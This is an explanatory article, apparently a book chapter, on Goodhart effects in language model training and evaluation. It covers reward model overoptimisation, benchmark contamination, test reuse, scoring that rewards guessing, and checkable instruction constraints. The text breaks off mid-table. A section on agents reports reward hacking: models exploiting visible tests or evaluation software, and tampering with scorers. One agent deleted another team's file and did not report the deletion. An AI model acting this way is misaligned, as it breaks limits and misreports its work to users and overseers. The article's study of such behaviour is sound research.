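The best-known measurements of this kind of failure come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of what happens when a model is optimised too hard against a learned reward. Judging thousands of model versions by hand would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They called its scores the "gold" reward and treated them as the true goal. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs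 of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model, or policy, against a proxy and tracked both its proxy and gold scores.

They used two kinds of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

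To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If P(x) is the probability that the optimised policy gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the original policy did, then

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the original policy gave two answers equally often and the new one always gives the first, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n selection, the team used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

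KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the fitted curves use its square root, d. With R as the average gold reward, measured from the original policy's average, they are

best-of-n:  R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning:  R = d(α − β log d)

In both curves, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

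The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero and the gold reward is α²/4β. At twice that distance, the gain has fallen back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values invented for illustration, choosing the best of 6 answers puts d at about 1 and the gold reward at 0.8. With 147 answers, d is 2 and the reward is 1.2. The reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, it falls slowly. With 22,000 answers it is back to 1.2, and losing the whole gain would take nearly 200 billion. Plotted against d, the curve is a symmetrical hill, but someone who increased n step by step would see a fast rise, a long plateau and a barely noticeable decline, while the proxy score kept rising throughout.

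Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

One riddle from the data, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the averages. Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But single questions do not follow the curve neatly. Among 30,000, the top choice was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Most people would say that the sponge is right, so the gold model's scores were flawed too.

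Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects, because purely regressional error of the kind derived above cannot produce a decline. The experiment did not test this interpretation directly. Gao and colleagues also pointed out a larger limit of the set-up. It measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not any gap between those labels and what people really want.

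### What later work confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation follows a similar curve even without an explicit reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which do not use one. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold reward, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. They also corrected for length, since models often learn to write longer answers because labellers tend to like them. The correction did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features the models had over-learned.

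Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With a tight KL budget, extra data is wasted, and with little data, extra optimisation is. The sensible budget therefore grows with the logarithm of M, so that collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

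They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much larger than the one from 2022, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward. But log M explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies, at least when the labels had no noise. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. If the rule is right, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

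In theory, more optimisation can make the true reward level off rather than fall. This happens if the proxy equals the best estimate of the true reward that the data allow, because such a proxy already corrects for regressional error. A fall means that the proxy scores some answers higher than the data justify. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and like Gao and colleagues they used a gold model in place of people. How well either set of curves describes training on human judgements is still unknown.

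### Causal effects

Two quantities can be correlated without one causing the other. Causal effects occur when someone changes the proxy, or something that influences it, without advancing the goal. Suppose a developer notices that models that write long solutions tend to be better at mathematics. This may be because capable models have more correct steps to show. If the developer then trains a weak model to write at length, its answers will look like those of a capable model, but its mathematics will be no better.

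Manheim and Garrabrant give a school example that applies readily to language models. Students' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains test-taking skills, both scores may rise, but the correlation between them is likely to weaken because the remaining differences in scores depend on other things. This does not mean that the students are worse off. In the starkest case, a teacher alters the grades, which changes only the measure.

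Garrabrant's original post explains how to recognise causal effects, which disappear when someone chooses among existing options by their proxy values instead of changing those values. Picking the model that writes the longest solutions might well yield one that is good at maths, even though training a model to write longer solutions would not. Training on a score therefore differs from selecting by it in kind as well as strength. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example at the time and considered such errors easy to avoid. That view is harder to defend for language models, because most of their training changes their behaviour to raise a measured quantity.

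Causal effects can be hard to tell from regressional ones in the data. Gao and colleagues expected the two to look similar in their experiments, because in both cases the gold reward rises less than one would predict from the proxy. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, call causality a central question in stating the law formally.

### Adversarial effects

Adversarial effects occur only when there is a second party with its own goals. Suppose a hospital chooses a chatbot by its score on a published list of 500 medical questions, and a supplier who wants the contract prepares a version of its chatbot specifically for those questions. The test might have been a good guide if nobody had known about it, but now it mostly measures how hard each supplier prepared.

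The supplier can use any of the other mechanisms. For example, it can look for answers that exploit the scoring rule at its extremes, or test many versions and submit the luckiest. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the other party already had its own aim from cases where the incentive created the problem. They call the second kind cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones.

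The model itself could also be the second party. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by the testing organisation METR that leading models exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. This behaviour means that we can no longer assume the model is passive, though it doesn't prove a hidden goal, since models could learn it directly from a reward for passing.

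*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends keeping the test secret as a defence against adversaries of ordinary ability. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless or helpful

Optimisation does not have to do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common extremely large errors are (the tails of the error distribution).

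Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse this problem in RLHF, where developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the policy close to the original. Their results depend on the error, which is the difference between the reward and actual usefulness. Error is light-tailed if the probability of large values falls at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution. If error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the model more and more useful. If error is heavy-tailed, some policies receive an enormous reward and incur almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original.

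Suppose one in a trillion of the original model's answers receives a reward above 10,000 through error alone. A policy that gives such an answer once in every thousand replies, and otherwise behaves like the original model, raises the average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence from sampling two answers and keeping the better one. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

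Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models and mostly found none. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 passages written by a language model, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous case. An automated search found odd strings with higher rewards, but a policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would need more than 13 nats of KL divergence to raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

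This part of the theory is reassuring for benchmarks. A percentage score cannot exceed 100 and a pass-or-fail reward cannot exceed 1, so neither can have a heavy tail in the strict sense. But an answer can still get full marks without being good.

Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on how useful the answer is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which usefulness is normal with variance 1. Answers with usefulness between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and all others are scored exactly. The score is right on average at every level of usefulness. Yet the example implies that an answer scoring 1.5 has an expected usefulness of about 0.9, while one scoring 4 has about 0.3. The higher scorer is the worse choice here, unlike in the regressional case, because excellent answers are so rare that nearly all very high scores belong to mediocre answers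 with a large error.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence most likely explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models Kwa's team examined had light tails. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) seeks a formal account of the law that does not assume independence.

A second condition for safety is that the proxy covers everything people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that optimises some valued attributes and ignores others while all of them compete for limited resources. A version of their example for language models might have four qualities: accuracy, completeness, clarity and tact. Usefulness is their sum, no quality can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose a benchmark measures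 only accuracy and completeness, and a model starts with 3 for each of them and 6.4 for both clarity and tact, a total of 18.8. Optimisation first helps, bringing all four qualities to 5 and the total to 20. If it continues, accuracy and completeness reach about 7.1 each while clarity and tact fall to zero. The benchmark score has then risen from 6 to 14.1, but usefulness has fallen from its starting value of 18.8 to 14.1.

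Their main theorem covers harsher cases, in which the ignored attributes can fall very low, and gives the conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy must eventually do unlimited damage. Like the declines from mismatched tasks in the weighted-average account, this result depends on unavoidable trade-offs. If the system can hold the ignored attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain.

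In this model, a proxy must cover every attribute people care about, but that may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the model and identifies conditions under which a proxy can lead to catastrophe even when the system's objective includes all of those attributes. A benchmark that tests every quality can therefore still combine the scores badly.

A third way to stay safe is to optimise less. Early optimisation helped in both the four-quality example and the 2022 curves, so a developer who stopped near the peak would keep most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so to find it a developer has to measure the goal separately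 and repeatedly during training.

Developers can also renew the proxy as the model changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation in small steps brings steady improvement if people keep updating the proxy to include what currently matters most, and if the system sacrifices other attributes only when this serves the proxy. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also implies a benefit. If a developer covers the same distance d in k stages and retrains the reward model on fresh judgements before each stage, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test, and the benefit must run out when the stages become very short.

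### What each mechanism predicts

A gap between score and usefulness is not enough to identify its cause. Ulurmak and Kurban call the four types of Goodhart effect "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when applied to language models, because identifying any of them requires evidence of the mechanism as well as the gap. A gap that existed before anyone optimised for the benchmark is not a Goodhart effect and may come from a poor choice of tasks.

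| Mechanism | What one would expect to observe | A check that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The chosen model does worse on a fresh test than on the one used to choose it, but higher scorers remain better on average | Repeat the test with new items of the same kind; the drop should be larger for noisier tests |
| Extremal | Usefulness rises with the score at first, then levels off or falls, while answers become unlike those the proxy was built on | Compare checkpoints from the same training run; a better proxy should delay the decline |
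| Causal | The score predicts usefulness among models that nobody trained to raise it, but not among those that somebody did | Train for the measured feature alone and see whether usefulness follows |
| Adversarial | Gaps are largest where someone knows the test and gains from a high score | Use a secret test, and compare the version entered with the version users receive |

The patterns can overlap. A model that does worse on new questions than on published ones may have been lucky on the published ones, or its developer may have trained it on them. Comparing it with other models tested under the same conditions helps, because luck should cause similar drops in all of them, whereas training on the published questions should add to the drop only in models that received it. A fall in usefulness during training is more informative, since independent, normally distributed error cannot cause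 it.

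## Training towards a test's items, format and scoring rule

Developers can raise a benchmark score in at least four ways that help users less than the score suggests. They can train a model on the test's own questions, which is called contamination, or on material that resembles the test without containing its questions, which is called training on the test task. They can also compare many versions of a model on the same questions and keep the one that scores highest, partly by luck. Finally, they can train a model into habits that the scoring rule rewards but users don't want, such as guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Fresh questions of the same kind will expose contamination and luck, but not practice with the format or a habit of guessing, because a new test with the same format and scoring rule rewards both again.

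### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is often accidental. Much pretraining text comes from the web, where people post benchmark questions along with the answers. Developers usually remove training documents that share long runs of words with a test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that paraphrased questions can get past such filters. Questions can also enter through other datasets derived from the benchmark. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties cannot measure it without access to the training data.

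One way round this is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Scale AI's annotators looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that needed about as many steps. Reviewers threw out any problem for which a second person, working without the answer, got a different result. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team chose 1,205 of these for the new test, GSM1k, so that its answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models find big numbers harder.

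Models could score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K simply because its problems are harder, so the team compared the two sets in several ways. People paid to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

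The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, scored lower, as did many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Scores for the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all. Even the models whose scores fell could do real arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

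The developers of the leading models may have cleaned their data more carefully, or those models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only that model.

Contamination was probably only part of the cause. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's questions. That probability had a modest rank correlation (0.36) with the size of the drop, with some exceptions. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, although their developers reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd assigned the questions a fairly low probability but had one of the largest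 drops. The team suspects that Math-Shepherd's reward model passed on information about the correct steps, and that some developers trained on similar problems or chose checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

These results describe models from mid-2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more recent search for contamination. In each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes a change, which must pass hidden checks. The original fixes are public because the projects are.

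For every task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the answer, so in the strongest cases another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of both when given only a task's ID number.

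OpenAI showed that models had seen test material, but did not report how many tasks were affected or estimate how much this raised scores. The GSM1k study measured how much scores were inflated, but its evidence for the cause was indirect.

### Practice with the format

Students who work through past papers do better in a new exam because they know both the subject and the format better. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that the same effect explains much of the apparent progress of language models around 2023. They do not regard it as cheating. Developers want models to answer questions, so they add questions and answers to the pretraining data, or choose that data by its effect on benchmark scores. But some developers do this more than others, which makes comparisons between their models unfair.

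The researchers tested 56 base models, meaning models without fine-tuning, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices at around that time, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from random guessing, and C is the computing used in pretraining. c marks the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is how quickly they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead when both use the same amount of pretraining computing. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

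They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and some went from random guessing to well above it. Models with more pretraining still scored higher after the extra training.

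The researchers also reproduced the gap on purpose by training copies of the older models on the task data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Training both groups further removed this lead too.

Practice with a test's format can raise a model's score even when the model has memorised none of the answers. Testers usually score ARC and HellaSwag, two other sets of multiple-choice questions, by checking which full answer a model rates as most probable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no visible advantage over older ones under this method, but scored higher when the same questions were rewritten in MMLU's style. Leaked answers should have helped with both versions, so the more likely explanation is that newer models had learned to handle MMLU's style of question.

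Whether users lose anything depends on what they want. Someone who chose a newer model for its 7-point lead on MMLU, hoping for wider knowledge, would mostly have got a model that was better at multiple choice. The 19-point lead on GSM8K may have been more useful. A parent who wants help with a child's word problems benefits from a model that has practised them, and is not going to fine-tune an older one to match it. The ordinary score is the better guide to how well a model does this task today, though the adjusted score is the better guide to what it learned in pretraining.

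Rankings on both benchmarks changed significantly after the adjustment, and some model families no longer appeared superior. The researchers therefore recommend giving all models the same task training before comparing them. This requires extra computing and works only if the tester can find enough suitable data. A developer with a large private collection of practice questions could keep its advantage.

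### Reusing the same test set

The regressional effect applies even to a developer who never trains on anything like the test. If 100 versions of a model would each get 80% of questions right in the long run, and all take the same 1,000-question test, luck gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the best version will probably score around 83%. That figure assumes independent errors, but versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the real effect is smaller.

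A test score can overstate a model's ability much more if the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. For example, a developer could fill in 101 answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, submit them all, and then reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%. The sheets would then be right about 51.3% of the time on average. If the developer combined them by choosing the most common answer to each question, the combined sheet would score about 60% on this test. It would get only about 50% on new questions, because all its information about the test came from the scores.

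Computer vision researchers had worried for years that something like this had happened in their field, because thousands of them had tuned models on the same few public test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images. But a model that had beaten another on the old images usually beat it on the new ones too, by a slightly larger margin.

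Reuse of the test does not easily explain this pattern. If later models owed their lead to years of tuning on the old images, that lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Hardt's ImageNot experiment found the same ranking on a deliberately different data set. Together, these results suggest that a public contest can identify better designs for years without replacing its questions.

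Models can keep their ranking on new questions even as their scores fall. A company that needs 90% accuracy to automate a task gains little from knowing that the best model is still the best if its accuracy has fallen to 78%. The GSM1k results also support Hardt's concern that some language models are better prepared for a test than others. The drops ranged from nothing to 8 points, so two models a few points apart on GSM8K could easily change places. Even if a ranking holds on new questions of the same kind, it may not hold for the other things people ask.

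### Scoring rules that reward guessing

A test with fresh, realistic and secret questions can still encourage bad behaviour if its scoring rule is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that these confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, persist partly because most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

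Under the usual scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it declines, so guessing never lowers its expected score. If the correct answer is a day of the year, a random guess has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. If the test gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the guessing model scores 70 and the cautious model scores 60, even though the guessing model gave 30 false answers and the cautious model gave none.

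Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 goes with a threshold of two-thirds.)

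| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The cautious model from the example still has 60 points under the new rule. The guesser has 70 minus 90, or −20.

The right rule for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be c/(1 + c), so a threshold of 0.75 suits someone for whom c is 3. People who ask about a drug dose would want a much higher threshold. People trying to remember a film's title can check a suggestion in seconds and would rather have a guess than no answer, so the usual rule suits them well enough. When users cannot easily check a fact, which is often why they ask, a rule that penalizes wrong answers is better.

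No single threshold suits every user, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work out the real harm of a mistake for every question and user. They suggest stating the threshold in each question's instructions instead. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy could then do best at every threshold, whereas under an unstated penalty it would have to guess how cautious to be.

Developers have little reason to train for such caution. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, and nine, including GPQA, IFEval and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a scale from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts. A separate test for hallucination would therefore have little influence compared with the existing ones. Kalai and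 colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored.

This argument about incentives proves that the usual rule favours guessing, but it does not measure how much more often models guess because developers pursued these scores. The same paper also shows that pretraining produces errors even from accurate text. For instance, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Scoring rules did not create these errors, but they can help explain why later training has not removed them.

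### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty scoring. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older coding benchmark. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each, and kept 500. Developers came to routinely report their scores on it when announcing new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

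The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden checks required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task's checks required a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description did not give that name, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the checks covered work that the description did not mention. One such task described a single bug, but its checks tested fixes for three.

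OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If passing those tasks requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, barely above the record at the time.

Some models had information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The checks for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, so a correct fix could still fail. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software being fixed, later added such a parameter, at around version 4.1.

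OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's tasks. The evidence is persuasive for the last few points of improvement, but earlier progress may still have been real, since OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal at first. Even a sound set of checks would not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, which is based on 484 of the tasks.

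OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after its search found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Agents that cheat during the task

Agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps, can also find the answer while taking the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the intended task.

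A stated scoring rule may be enough to prompt cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Rejection was a weak deterrent, since 34% cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat.

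Models differ widely in how often they do this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out of training data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

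| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so how it ranks against its nearest rivals is uncertain. But the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

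The rates do not show why a model cheats. Training on rewards that a program checks is an obvious possible cause, but developers use such rewards widely, and the rates for Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Whatever the cause, a user who gives such a model a real task may find that it has deleted a file and reported success.

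## When the reward checks only the stated constraints

Some scoring programs check only part of what the user asked for, so a model can also earn full marks without cheating and still not do the task. In the best-documented case, instruction following, developers use the same small programs to test and train models. These programs check whether a response meets the conditions attached to a request, but not whether it carries out the request itself.

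### How IFEval works

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted a test that needed neither human raters nor AI judges. The Google team therefore limited its benchmark, IFEval, to conditions that a short program can check, which excludes requests such as a funny tone. The team wrote 25 templates with blanks for words or numbers. The conditions include a minimum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, a list of forbidden words, an answer entirely in capitals and an answer without commas.

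The team attached one to three of these conditions to each request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand. The test has 541 prompts. One is a request for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, along with the location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. But the checker only counts the words, so "I have no idea" would also pass.

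IFEval has a strict and a loose score. Under the strict rule, an email that must end with a certain sentence fails if the model puts that sentence in bold, because the added asterisks prevent an exact match. The loose rule repeats the check after removing such marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This allows an opening like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that is one line too long. In 2023, GPT-4 met every condition in 76.9% of prompts under the strict rule. By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

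### How the checkers became rewards

Lambert and colleagues were already using checkers like IFEval's as rewards for Tülu 3 in 2024. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraints for training and published a full recipe the next year. They call the method IF-RLVR, though "constraint training" is a plainer name. Developers still use it. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss universities. About 80,000 of its 349,300 reinforcement learning examples were instructions with checkable constraints.

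One training step goes like this:

1. The training program takes a request from a public data set, such as "Explain how vaccines work."
2. It adds up to five or six constraints and avoids combinations that contradict each other. Here they might be three paragraphs, no commas, and the word "immune" at least twice.
3. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16.
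4. A separate checker for each constraint returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.
5. The program adds up the results, with weights if the developer wants them. With equal weights, the reward can simply be the share of constraints met.
6. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

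With four invented answers to the vaccine prompt, the average reward is 0.75:

| Answer | Constraints met | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation that meets every constraint | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Three paragraphs, each consisting of "Immune." | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Good explanation with commas | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Good explanation with commas and a fourth paragraph | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.42 |

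The update encourages the useless answer as much as the best one, and discourages two good explanations. Over many steps, short answers also have an advantage because they have fewer chances to break a rule. If each sentence had a 5% chance of containing a comma, a 20-sentence explanation would pass the comma check 36% of the time, and a two-sentence explanation 90% of the time. A model can therefore drift towards saying very little, even if it rarely did so at first.

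### IFBench and its first warning

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that high IFEval scores came partly from practice with its 25 templates. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Most prompts combine an unpublished request from a real chatbot conversation with one or two constraints, and people checked that the constraints were compatible with the request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

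Some of this gap must come from difficulty, because the team deliberately chose hard constraints, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. But the team also found direct evidence that models learn narrow versions of a skill. A model trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, did consistently worse than a model trained on the range in the test.

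Constraint training greatly improved scores on both benchmarks. The table compares the DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
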